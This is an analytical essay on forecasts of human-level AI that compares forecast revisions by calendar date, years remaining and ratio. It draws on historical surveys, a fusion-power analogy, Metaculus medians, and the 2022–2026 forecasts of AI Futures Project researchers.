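For the full set to match the failures, the people forecasting in 2010 would have to favor shorter timelines. If six of them said 10 years, three said 20 and none said 30, the full set would have nine, six and three forecasts of those lengths, the same proportions as the failures. A match therefore suggests that new forecasts are unlike the old ones, the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala concluded. The distortion would be small if a century separated each group from the next, because every old prediction would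 have come due. But in the real data, predictions typically looked about twenty years ahead and were made about twenty years apart.

This removes an argument against recent forecasts but doesn't show that they are reliable. AI Impacts makes the same point. Its direct comparison found that predictions from before and after 2000 were fairly similar, and it says that if the old methods were bad, that is some evidence against the new ones.

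Lists of famous mistakes also make past forecasters look more optimistic as a group than they were. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, includes Herbert Simon's 1965 claim that machines would do any human work within twenty years, and Marvin Minsky's 1970 claim that average human intelligence was three to eight years away. The 25 people who answered "more than 50 years" in Michie's poll could not have appeared among its falsified entries, because they gave no date by which AI would arrive.

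The 15 failed predictions are also weaker evidence than 15 independent failures would be, because they were all wrong for the same reason, which is that nobody had built human-level AI by 2012. Similarly, wrong weather forecasts on 15 different days would be much stronger evidence about a forecaster's skill than 15 people's wrong forecasts of the same event.

### Does a constant distance discredit forecasters?

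If the slope really is 1, forecasters have kept placing AI about the same number of years away since the 1950s, even as computers became vastly faster, whole approaches to AI rose and collapsed, and funding came and went. AI Impacts argues that in that case, people were probably not basing their predictions on what was going on around them. At the very least, time had passed, and a forecast that doesn't account for even that seems to contain no information about when AI will come.

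A forecaster who believes in a constant hazard rate should keep giving the same number of years, and AI Impacts grants that such beliefs weaken the case against unchanging forecasts. But this defense is less convincing when the forecast has stayed at twenty years for several decades. If the median wait is always twenty years, AI has an even chance of arriving in each twenty-year period, so the chance of sixty years without it is one in eight. That isn't low enough to prove the belief wrong, but a sensible forecaster would begin to suspect that the true rate is lower. Under Laplace's rule, which allows for this doubt, the median wait grows by one year for each year that passes without AI.

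A forecaster who reasons that way will stay at twenty years only if there is enough good news to cancel that growth. A slope of 1 alone therefore can't show whether forecasters paid no attention, assumed a constant hazard rate and saw nothing surprising, or saw steady progress on a problem that kept turning out harder than they had thought.

How forecasts respond to events is more informative. If forecasters said "twenty years" out of habit, they would keep saying it after both good and bad news. Instead, the median in the 1972 poll was well above twenty years, at a time when doubts about the field were growing and Hubert Dreyfus had his skeptical book *What Computers Can't Do* published that same year. Forecasts also shortened sharply after 2020.

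*Update on all the AI predictions* (Grace, 2015) treats the supposed twenty-year bias as one of the weaker complaints about AI forecasts. Grace had two better reasons for distrusting them, neither of which would show up in the slope. She found little reasoning behind the predictions and suspected that most were gut reactions. Forecasters also used "human-level AI" to mean anything from a near-perfect replica of a person to software that could do a person's job for less money, so they may not have been predicting the same event.

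### People who hold their dates in a crowd that doesn't

A group's average forecast date can recede even if no member ever changes their forecast. The Maes–Garreau law would have this effect if it were true. Suppose everyone forecasts that AI will arrive in the year they turn 80 and never changes that forecast, so each person's slope is 0. If the people making forecasts are always 60 on average, because older people leave and younger people join, the average forecast is always twenty years away and the group's slope is 1.

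The historical dataset can't show whether individual forecasters moved their predicted dates later as time passed, because AI Impacts removed repeat predictions, leaving most forecasters with a single entry. Bostrom's sentence describes an expected date that no particular forecaster needs to have held.

An individual forecaster can instead keep the same date, as Ray Kurzweil has. In 1999, he forecast that computers would match human intelligence in every domain by 2029, TIME reports. He still gave that date in September 2026, according to *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, a news story on the Hungarian site ma.hu. Over those 27 years, the time remaining until his date fell from 30 years to three.

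Kurzweil's date has stayed the same, but the event he predicts may have changed. Armstrong and Sotala quote him as calling 2029 a "consistent" prediction for when a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation. TWiT, a podcast network, gives his definition of AGI as matching experts in every field at once, which is much harder. If he moved to the harder target and kept the date, his forecast became more optimistic.

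Whether Kurzweil has revised his view in other respects depends on how he made the original forecast. If he had assumed a constant hazard rate, the passage of 27 years would have moved his median to 2056, so repeating 2029 would be a net update of 27 years toward an earlier date. But his forecast doesn't come from a hazard rate. He told Science Friday, a radio program, that he had estimated how much computation human abilities require and extrapolated a long-running trend in its price to get the year. Someone who trusts a trend that much is close to certain of the date and has no reason to move it while the trend continues.

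Armstrong and Sotala distinguish forecasters who expect AI to result from "grind", a large but predictable amount of work, from those who think it needs new insights. Forecasters who expect grind have reason to keep a fixed date, because each year completes part of the work, while those who expect an insight that could come at any time have reason to keep the number of years remaining constant. Forecasts based on computing power are of the first kind, and Armstrong and Sotala object that they often don't show that hardware is all that's missing.

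A forecast given in years remaining can also nearly match one given as a calendar date by chance. Twenty years from Quiggin's October 2026 post, which jokes about a forecast that never comes true, is 2046. That is one year after Kurzweil's fixed date for the Singularity, which the Hungarian story from September 2026 gives as 2045.

### The same joke about fusion power

Quiggin's subtitle borrows from an older joke that fusion power is always thirty years away. In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) collected 45 publications from 1986 to 2022 and tabulated how far away each put fusion. They fitted straight lines to years remaining, separately for the first demonstration plant and the first commercial one. One sentence in their text assigns the steeper slope to the wrong type of plant, so the figures below follow their table of results. Adding 1 to each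 slope gives how far the predicted date moves per calendar year. The published results are also detailed enough to test whether each slope differs from zero.

| Plant | Slope, years remaining | Slope, date | Chance result if distance is constant | Chance result if date is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | −0.25 | 0.75 | p = 0.21 | p = 0.001 |
| Commercial | −0.43 | 0.57 | p = 0.17 | p = 0.07 |

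The data for a demonstration plant rule out a fixed date and are compatible with the joke, but the data for a commercial plant don't clearly rule out either.

Takeda and colleagues nonetheless declare the joke "proven wrong, technically speaking", because a curve fits better than the straight line. By their account, fusion was 19.3 years away thirty years ago, 28.3 twenty years ago, 27.8 ten years ago and 17.8 now, which they say shows accelerating progress. Taking "now" as 2022, the last year of their data, these figures put fusion's arrival in 2011, 2030, 2040 and 2040. The acceleration they describe is an expected date that moved later and then stayed the same for ten years. That may well reflect good news, as in Anna's case, but the expected date did not move earlier.

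The data also include about a dozen quotations that repeat the joke. One comes from a 2011 book that set out to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away, and the table lists it as a 50-year forecast. Takeda and colleagues defend counting these quotations as forecasts by arguing that authors choose which numbers to repeat. But the number in the joke is 50 years in their table from 1996 to 2011 and 30 from 2018 onward, so some of the measured progress is a change in the joke's wording.

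The forecasts that one plasma physicist remembers have an even steeper slope. In *Fusion power's future*, a letter to *Physics Today*, Turchi (2022) recalls that when fusion programs were ten years old the reactor was ten years away, after twenty years it was twenty years away, and so on to more than fifty. The years remaining grow by one each year, so the predicted date moves two years later each year. Laplace's rule produces the same drift, and forecasters who knew only how long fusion had already taken would have been right to make these forecasts. Turchi blames enthusiasm that went beyond the facts.

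Funding may also explain why fusion always seemed thirty years away, regardless of the forecasters' psychology. Paz-Soldan, in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*, argues that for much of that time governments funded the work too little to complete it. Budgets rose during the energy crisis of the 1970s and collapsed when oil prices fell in the late 1980s. If "thirty years" meant thirty years of adequate funding, then fusion was still just as far away after each year without it, and the forecast was never really tested. Some AI forecasts may have carried the same unstated condition through years of low funding, though the historical dataset has no column for it.

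Takeda repeated his result in May 2026, in Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?*, writing that scientists now believe fusion is "only 17.8 years away". That means 2040 if counted from 2022, but 2044 if counted from the day he wrote. Repeating the figure in 2026 therefore made the implied date four years later, even if no scientist had changed a forecast.

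## Reading the trend in a crowd forecast

Surveys produce a median every year or so, and most people in the historical dataset made only one prediction. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, updates its median whenever forecasters add or change an entry. Its record is therefore nearly continuous, and people are tempted to extend the trend into the future.

### Two questions and their medians

The site has two long-running questions about AGI. The older one (the "weak question") is Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which opened in January 2020. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) lists its four requirements for a single system: pass a Turing test, score at least 600 on the math SAT, do well on a set of language puzzles and play the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The harder one (the "general question") is Metaculus' *When will the first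 general AI system be devised* (2020), which opened that August. Among other things, it requires the system to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to expose the machine, and to assemble a model car from instructions.

Most early readings of the weak question come from Leong's *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) and the comments below it. The blog post New Savanna's *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022) covers the rest of 2022, and saved copies of Metaculus pages cover later years. A date given only as a year counts as the middle of that year.

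| Weak question, forecast made | Median arrival date | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | 2032 | 11.6 |
| February 2021 | 2036 | 15.4 |
| October 2021 | 2047 | 25.7 |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | 14.2 |
| 19 June 2022 | January 2029 | 6.6 |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 | 4.9 |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | 2.0 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | 2.0 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | 2.0 |

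From December 2024 to June 2026, the Metaculus median for weak AGI stayed two years away. The forecast date moved 18 months later in 18 months, which is Boris's pattern on a small scale. By October 2026, the median had moved earlier to September 2027, about a year away.

For the general question, the 2020 and December 2024 readings come from *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours. The March 2023 reading comes from Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023). The January 2024 reading comes from *Big Ideas 2024* (2024), the annual report of the investment firm ARK Invest. The other readings come from saved copies of the site.

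| General question, forecast made | Median arrival date | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2070 | 50 |
| March 2023 | about 2033 | 10 |
| January 2024 | about 2032 | 8 |
| December 2024 | 2031 | 6.5 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | 5.1 |
| October 2025 | June 2033 | 7.6 |
| February 2026 | 2033 | 7.4 |
| June 2026 | February 2033 | 6.7 |
| December 2026 | April 2030 | 3.4 |

Neither question quite matches what most people mean by AGI. 80,000 Hours considers the general question too strict because it includes robotics, but also too lenient because a system could meet its conditions without being able to do most remote jobs.

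### The drift of 2021

Between November 2020 and October 2021, the weak question's median shifted later by 15 years. Elapsed time alone should produce some drift in that direction, so the first step is to check how much drift to expect from it.

On 8 February 2021, Astral Codex Ten recorded the forecast as a 25% chance by 2029, 50% by 2036 and 75% by 2059. If the first 25% was spread evenly over the years to 2029, about 2% of the probability fell in the next eight months. Removing that 2% and rescaling the rest moves the median to the date that had a 51% chance in the old forecast. Beyond the old median, the forecast rises 25 percentage points in 23 years, or one point in about 11 months, so elapsed time alone would have moved the median from 2036 to about 2037. It moved to 2047, so the net update was about ten years later.

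It isn't clear what the forecasters had learned. One commenter on Leong's 2022 post wondered whether people had expected OpenAI to announce GPT-4 and moved their dates later when it didn't. A commenter on the 2023 post remembered a lot of evidence in 2021 that larger models worked better, which should have moved dates earlier.

Perhaps few individuals changed their minds. When the median fell in April 2022, another commenter counted 354 forecasters on the question, up from 284 a month earlier. If the newcomers had shorter timelines than existing forecasters, they could have lowered the median without anyone revising a forecast. Newcomers with longer timelines could also have raised it in 2021. The median alone can't show whether it moved because newcomers joined or because existing forecasters revised their forecasts.

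Some forecasts change too quickly for elapsed time to matter. On 19 April 2022, New Savanna recorded the forecast date for the weak question at about 2 p.m. and again at 4:42 p.m., and the second date was five months earlier than the first.

### Three pictures of the same fall

People have often cited the big fall in the general question's median between 2020 and 2024 as evidence for short timelines. Three well-known presentations of the fall use different measures.

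| Presentation | As published | In the other measure |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 regression | Date moves 5.5 years earlier per year | Years remaining fall by 6.5 per year |
| ARK Invest | 80, 50, 34, 18 and 8 years away | About 2100, 2072, 2057, 2041 and 2032 |
| 80,000 Hours | 50 years away in 2020, then 2033 in February 2026 | About 2070, then 7.4 years away |

The regression appeared in the LessWrong forum discussion of Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023). It fits a straight line to the predicted dates. That line meets the chart's diagonal, where the predicted date equals the current date, on 9 October 2025.

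Converting the slope to years remaining subtracts one, so a fall of 5.5 years per year becomes a fall of 6.5. This is a small change to an already steep trend, but a chart of years remaining makes it easier to see how odd the extrapolation is. The crossing point is now where the line reaches zero years. If the line is extended one more year, forecasters would be saying that AGI had arrived six and a half years ago.

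The line also fitted the latest forecasts badly. Its slope and crossing point imply a forecast of about 16.5 years until AGI in late March 2023, when the actual median forecast was about ten years.

ARK Invest's chart shows years remaining on a logarithmic scale, so equal vertical distances represent equal ratios. The forecast falls from 80 years before GPT-3 to 50 before Google's LaMDA 2, 34 before ChatGPT, 18 before GPT-4 and 8 in January 2024. The fall mostly gets steeper on this scale, because the first step cuts the years remaining by three eighths and the last cuts them by more than half. Each forecast can be converted to a calendar date by adding it to the date of the launch that followed, or to January 2024 for the last one. Those dates move earlier by 28, 15, 16 and then 9 years. The same forecasts therefore seem to be falling faster on the chart but slowing when measured by calendar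 date.

The 80-year figure is somewhat doubtful. The general question opened about three months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, so nobody could have answered it before then. According to its note, ARK derived some of the estimates from the weaker benchmark. Without the 80-year figure, the fall is about sixfold instead of tenfold.

ARK then extends the chart with two lines, "If forecast is well-tuned" and "If forecast error continues". A well-tuned forecast would keep its date of about 2032, so the years remaining would fall by one each year. On a log scale, even this unchanged forecast bends downward, because halving from eight years to four takes four years, but halving from two to one takes only one. A log scale has no zero, and this chart ends at one year, so a line that reaches the bottom means the crowd expects AGI in a year, not that AGI has arrived.

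The second label applies only if past revisions corrected errors and more errors of the same kind remain. A forecaster who moved a date earlier after seeing GPT-4 may have had a good forecast before seeing it.

By December 2026, almost three years later, a fixed date of 2032 would be about five years away. If the years remaining had kept falling tenfold every four years, there would be about one and a half left. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* showed 15 April 2030, or 3.4 years away, between the two lines. In October 2025, however, the crowd's forecast of 7.6 years was above both.

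The 80,000 Hours review gives the 2020 median as "50 years away" and then switches to dates, so readers have to subtract to compare them. The median fell by 37 years measured by date and by about 43 measured by years remaining, but either figure gives the same impression. The caption on the review's graph is a bigger problem because it puts AGI five years away, while the 2033 date in the text was more than seven years away. Five years was about right in early 2025.

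### Why extending the line doesn't work

A forecaster who believed the regression in March 2023 would have expected to think, in October 2025, that AGI was arriving that month. They should therefore have forecast October 2025 immediately, instead of 2033. If every forecaster had done this, the median would have fallen to October 2025 at once and the downward trend would have ended.

This is conservation of expected evidence applied to a chart. Elapsed time predictably moves a median later, so it can't explain a trend toward earlier dates. A long-tailed forecast can be expected to move slightly earlier most of the time, but that would hardly explain a shift of more than five years per year.

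The answer also depends on where the fit begins. Another reader of Leong's 2023 post used only the forecasts from 2022 onward. The forecast date then moved 16 years earlier per calendar year, so the years remaining fell by 17 per year, and the line met the diagonal on 31 October 2023. Dropping the older data moved the extrapolated date of AGI almost two years earlier. Even downloading the data again had changed the slope of the original fit from 6.5 to 5.5 and moved its crossing point by four months.

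Choosing the window that fits best does not guarantee a sensible forecast. The 2022 line matches the actual median in late March 2023 far better than the original line does, putting AGI about ten years away, but it also gave the more absurd forecast, of AGI in seven months.

A line fitted to the weak question in October 2021 is an even clearer case. Over the previous 11 months, the median date had moved later at about 16 years per year. If that trend had continued, AGI would have gotten 15 years further away each year and would never have arrived. Six months later, the median was back at 2036.

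A commenter on the 2023 post suggested that forecasters made one large update in early 2022, with forecasts roughly level before and after, rather than following a steady trend. If so, the slope reflects only how much of the flat periods before and after the update the analyst includes. AGI had not arrived by Halloween 2023 or by 9 October 2025. Three weeks after the second date, the Metaculus median was June 2033.

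### Do crowds update too slowly?

This assumes that forecasters respond promptly to what they learn. If they take months to update on news, a fall in the median does predict a further fall, and ARK's second line has some justification.

Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020) provides one fairly direct test. It opened in July 2020 and asked forecasters to predict what date top forecasters would give for the first AGI on July 1, 2022. When it closed in late April 2022, the crowd's median answer was May 2035, with only a 25% chance of a date before May 2031. The correct answer was June 2030, so the crowd had missed a revision of about five years that was nine weeks away. But this is one question with 81 forecasters, and it closed during the steepest fall in the weak question's record. News in May and June may account for much of the miss.

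If forecasters are slow to update, a rise today should predict another rise tomorrow. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* ran a broader test on about 1,000 yes-or-no questions and found that a rise generally predicted a fall, probably because small crowds are noisy. The questions with the most forecasters had slight momentum over one day and none over two. Scott Alexander, the blogger whose suspicion prompted the test, later gave its answer as "probably no" in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 6/14/22* (2022). This is reassuring about questions that people check every day, but forecasters who revisit their AGI date twice a year could be very slow without it showing in two days of data.

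Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions of AI progress with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected too little. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054, but AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

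However, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. Forecasters who predict too late a date also aren't necessarily slow to revise their forecasts. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent speed-up would last, so his own forecasts often fell midway between the faster and slower trends. He had corrected this by the end of the year.

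The 2026 forecasts on the general question look more like slow updating. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) says he recorded a video about why experts' timelines had lengthened, but by the time he published it, around February, a large shift back toward short timelines was well underway. The Metaculus median was still February 2033 on 20 June, and reached November 2030 only by October. Forecasters may have been months behind the news, or may have doubted that better coding agents would help a robot assemble a model car.

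Even if crowds update slowly, extending their forecasts in a straight line isn't justified. Suppose a crowd's median is 2050 when news arrives that should move it to 2035, and forecasters close a fifth of the remaining gap each month. The median moves to 2047, then 2044.6, then 2042.7, in ever smaller steps. An analyst who fits a line to those first three months will predict AGI within the next nine months, although the median will level off at 2035. Slow updating is a reason to expect some further movement in the same direction. To estimate how much, the analyst has to estimate where the forecast should be, which requires a forecast of AGI itself.

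### The reversal after 2024

The general question's median was 2031 in December 2024 and 2033 in February 2026, which 80,000 Hours describes as a rise of two years. Measured in years remaining, the median rose only ten months, from about 6.5 years to 7.4. The timeline got longer by both measures, but 14 months of the two-year rise by date only offset the time that passed between the two forecasts.

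The net update may be smaller still. In December 2024 the crowd gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027. If that probability is spread evenly, about 11 percentage points of it fell before February 2026, so the no-news median is roughly the date by which the crowd had originally given AGI a 56% chance. In a saved copy of the Metaculus page from February 2025, the 50% and 75% dates were eight years apart. At that rate, going from 50% to 56% takes almost two years, which puts the no-news median at about 2033.

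The actual forecast matched this estimate, which suggests that forecasters in February 2026 were about as optimistic as in December 2024, after allowing for 14 months without AGI. The formula overstates the drift for a crowd, as it does for a survey, so the net update could be anywhere from zero to two years later. We can't tell from the published figures whether the crowd had become more pessimistic.

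But starting two months later gives a different result. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* describes how timelines shortened early that year, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and lengthened in the second half. The crowd's median followed the same course. It was April 2030 in February 2025 and June 2033 by the end of October, which is three years later by date and adds two and a half years to the time remaining. Elapsed time explains at most about 1.7 years of that change, so forecasters became more pessimistic over this period. A comparison from one winter to the next mostly misses this, because the early shortening and later lengthening largely cancel.

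By December 2026 the median had returned to April 2030, 11 days later than the date in the February 2025 copy. A chart of dates therefore shows almost no net change, although the forecast time remaining had fallen by 1.7 years. The old forecast's 25% date, in October 2026, had also passed without AGI. If forecasters had learned nothing else since February 2025, their median would have moved to about April 2034, halfway between the old 50% and 75% dates. Forecasters who again said April 2030 therefore expected AGI up to four years earlier than they would have without other news.

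## Judging revisions when the forecast is only a few years off

By December 2026, forecasters on Metaculus put AGI 3.4 years away, and some individuals put it closer. One year is only 2% of a 45-year forecast, but it is a third of a three-year one. Someone who predicted in 2024 that AGI would arrive in 2027, and still predicted 2027 when asked in 2026, kept the same date while the years remaining fell by two thirds, from three to one.

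### Dividing instead of subtracting

For short forecasts, it helps to add the ratio of new to old years remaining:

q = R₂ / R₁

If a forecaster keeps the same calendar date, the ratio of years remaining now to years remaining originally is 1 minus the share of the original wait that has passed. After one year, that is 0.98 for the 45-year forecast and 0.67 for the three-year one. The ratio stays at 1 only if the forecaster moves the date later by as much time as has passed.

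If the hazard rate is constant, the median wait is inversely proportional to it, so halving the years remaining means roughly doubling the chance of AGI per year. Revisions from 40 years to 20 and from four years to two both roughly double that chance, although the first is ten times as large in years.

Rounding alone can throw the ratio off by about 20% for a forecast like "2027" made in January 2025, which could mean anything from two to three years away. The ratio also exaggerates changes right before the event. Going from two weeks to one week halves the wait, just as going from 20 years to ten does, but only the longer forecast leaves people time to change their plans.

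### Two forecasters at the same organization

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland work at AI Futures Project, and each has published many median forecasts for AGI. Kokotajlo's earliest medians are rough. AI Futures Project inferred his 2018 median of 2070 from a 30% chance by 2040, and his November 2020 forecast of 2030 was for a "point of no return" rather than AGI. The record is better from December 2022, when his median fell to 2027.

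He still gave 2027 in January 2025. In February he moved to 2028, mainly because an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic convinced him, though he suspected that a slowdown in pretraining had already shaped his intuitions. By November 2025 he said "around 2030". In the table, a year given without a month means the middle of that year. The table shows the net update as a range, from the near-certain baseline to the constant-hazard one.

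| Revision | Change in date | Years elapsed | Change in years remaining | Ratio | Net update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, Dec 2022 → Jan 2025 | 0 | 2.1 | −2.1 | 0.54 | 0 to −2.1 |
| Kokotajlo, Jan 2025 → Nov 2025 | +3.0 | 0.8 | +2.2 | 1.9 | +3.0 to +2.2 |
| Kokotajlo, Dec 2022 → Nov 2025 | +3.0 | 2.9 | +0.1 | 1.0 | +3.0 to +0.1 |
| Lifland, Jul 2022 → Apr 2025 | −19.0 | 2.7 | −21.7 | 0.22 | −19.0 to −21.7 |
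| Lifland, Apr 2025 → Nov 2025 | +4.0 | 0.6 | +3.4 | 1.5 | +4.0 to +3.4 |

Kokotajlo held his date for two years, as Anna did, and then pushed it three years further out over ten months. He never revised it as Boris did, but his forecast looks like Boris's over the whole period from 2022 to 2025, because he put AGI about 4.5 years away at the start and 4.6 years away at the end.

Whether he had become more pessimistic over those three years depends on the baseline, and his April 2025 forecast is some evidence about which one fits. He considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, so he presumably gave 2025 a smaller chance than 2027 or 2028. When the chance per year is lower today than at the median date, each year that passes without AGI moves the median later by less than half a year. If his 2022 forecast had a similar shape, waiting explains at most a year and a half of the three-year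 change, and the remaining 1.5 to three years reflect a loss of confidence in short timelines, even though his median stayed the same number of years away.

Lifland began with a much later median, 2060 in 2021. It moved to 2050 in July 2022 and 2038 in January 2024, then to 2031 in April 2025, partly because the group's own model gave earlier dates than he had expected. The choice of baseline hardly matters for a fall of that size. By November his median had moved back to 2035, partly because the group had corrected errors in the model.

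Between April and November 2025, Lifland moved his forecast four years later and Kokotajlo moved his two years later. Although Lifland's change in date was twice as large, the two revisions were about the same in proportion to the time each forecaster had expected to wait. Lifland's years remaining grew by a factor of 1.5 and Kokotajlo's by a factor of 1.4, a difference well within the rounding error.

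### From 2027 to "2034"

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario describing how AI might advance to superintelligence by the end of 2027. In January 2026, after the group released a new forecasting model, newspapers told a simpler story. The Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and The Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror carried similar stories.

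AI Futures Project replied that several of these articles compared two different kinds of number. The scenario's 2027 was the group's modal year, while the newer dates were medians or the output of a model with every parameter set to its median. Some articles also implied that the group had been confident of 2027. Several mistook the default dates on the model's website, which used Lifland's parameters, for Kokotajlo's view.

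The group accepted part of the blame because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. The scenario's history also contributed to the problem. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. By publication, his median had moved to 2028, and 2027 was only the mode.

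Voss (2026) was still making this mistake in October 2026, reporting in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034, a change of seven years. One of those years comes from starting at the mode instead of the April 2025 median. About two and a half are real, because his median did move from 2028 to December 2030. The other three and a half don't correspond to any revision he made and probably come from the website's default settings, since Lifland's own median was January 2035.

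"Delay" was the right word, because Kokotajlo's AGI date moved later, his years remaining grew from 3.2 to 4.9, and waiting alone can't explain the change under any baseline that fits a forecast this short. But his years remaining grew by a factor of 1.5, while the figures Voss gives imply a factor of almost four. Those figures were also out of date by October, because the group had twice moved its forecasts to earlier dates that year.

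### Three revisions in 2026

The first of those moves came in April. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) mostly discusses Automated Coder, a milestone short of AGI at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Over about three months, Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their AGI medians also shifted earlier by about a year and a half.

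Kokotajlo's forecast for Automated Coder fell from about 3.8 years remaining to 2.2, a ratio of 0.6. Only a quarter of a year of that drop came from time passing. Lifland's forecast fell from about six years remaining to 4.2, a ratio of 0.7.

Some of this came from new measurements. METR's time horizons, which measure the length of software task that AI can complete, were growing faster than the group had thought, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. But he also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. Dividing the target by three removes 1.6 doublings, which at four months each brings the forecast about six months closer even if AI advances no faster.

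The next revision came in August. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says that timelines "haven't changed much (they got slightly shorter)", referring to the forecast dates. Four months had passed, so even if the date had stayed at mid-2028, the time remaining until Automated Coder would have fallen by 15%.

That update also shows why a constant hazard rate is a poor baseline for this group. One of its methods tracks how many times faster AI makes programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speedup of 2x today, 20x for an Automated Coder, and five months for the gain above 1x to double. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the method gives about May 2028. Forecasters who use this method expect to see progress along the way, so their date stays the same if the trend continues and moves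 four months later if four months pass and programmers are no faster.

From August, all the forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Until then, AI Futures Project had not made clear whether its dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns, such as government intervention, and some of the forecasters had explicitly left them out. The new assumption alone would make the date earlier for any forecaster who had been allowing for a slowdown.

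The next change was much larger. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, had given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

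His median for this milestone therefore moved at least a year earlier, from about 2.4 years away to at most 1.1, a ratio below one half. The group had been badly surprised, since even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, AI had less than a 4% chance of speeding up progress this much by November.

The group's forecasters now gave AGI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In late November, Patel (2026) reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. After moving his forecast to 2030 and beyond, he had returned to the year he named in December 2022. His forecast date is nearly the same as it was four years ago, but the time he expects to remain before AGI has fallen from four and a half years to about one.

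Others thought the reaction was too strong. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's findings concern the automation of AI research and are no evidence about whether such automation leads quickly to AI that beats experts at everything. Someone who accepts this can make a large net update on the Superhuman AI Researcher and a small one on AGI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also complains that many people were "fixing their failure to update previously", because AI companies had been describing their faster pace for months. If he is right, the size of the November revisions reflects when people paid attention as well as what METR found.

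Medians can make disagreements about timelines look larger than they are. In the debate that Patel hosted, the researcher Ege Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, more than 13 years away, while Kokotajlo's median for superintelligence was about one year away. But Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%. They agreed that this was not a huge difference.

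### Speed relative to a written scenario

AI Futures Project also uses a third measure, which tracks how fast AI is progressing relative to the many dated predictions in *AI 2027*. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, call this the pace of progress. A pace of 1 means that events are on schedule, and a pace of 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast.

The individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. Averaging by category gave a pace between 58% and 66%, which the authors rounded to 65%. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they consider that a worse indicator.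 By July, more data had raised the preferred figure to about 75%, and in August the group gave a range of 70% to 90%.

Dividing the scenario's time to a milestone by the pace of progress gives the time needed, and so the date. The scenario takes 21 months to go from its start in April 2025 to full coding automation around the beginning of 2027. At 75% of that speed, the same progress takes 21/0.75 = 28 months, ending in August 2027. This is the "mid-2027" date in the group's August update.

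| Pace | Months from April 2025 | Full coding automation |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 35 | March 2028 |
| 70% | 30 | October 2027 |
| 75% | 28 | August 2027 |
| 90% | 23 | March 2027 |

A steady pace gives a fixed date only if the forecaster applies it to the future as well as the past. By August 2026, 16 months had passed, and at a 75% pace events had covered 12 months of the scenario, leaving nine. A forecaster who assumes those nine months will run on schedule gets May 2027, and will have to move the date three months later every year while the real pace stays at 75%. If the forecaster instead assumes the lag will continue, the remaining nine months take 12, and the date is August 2027 again.

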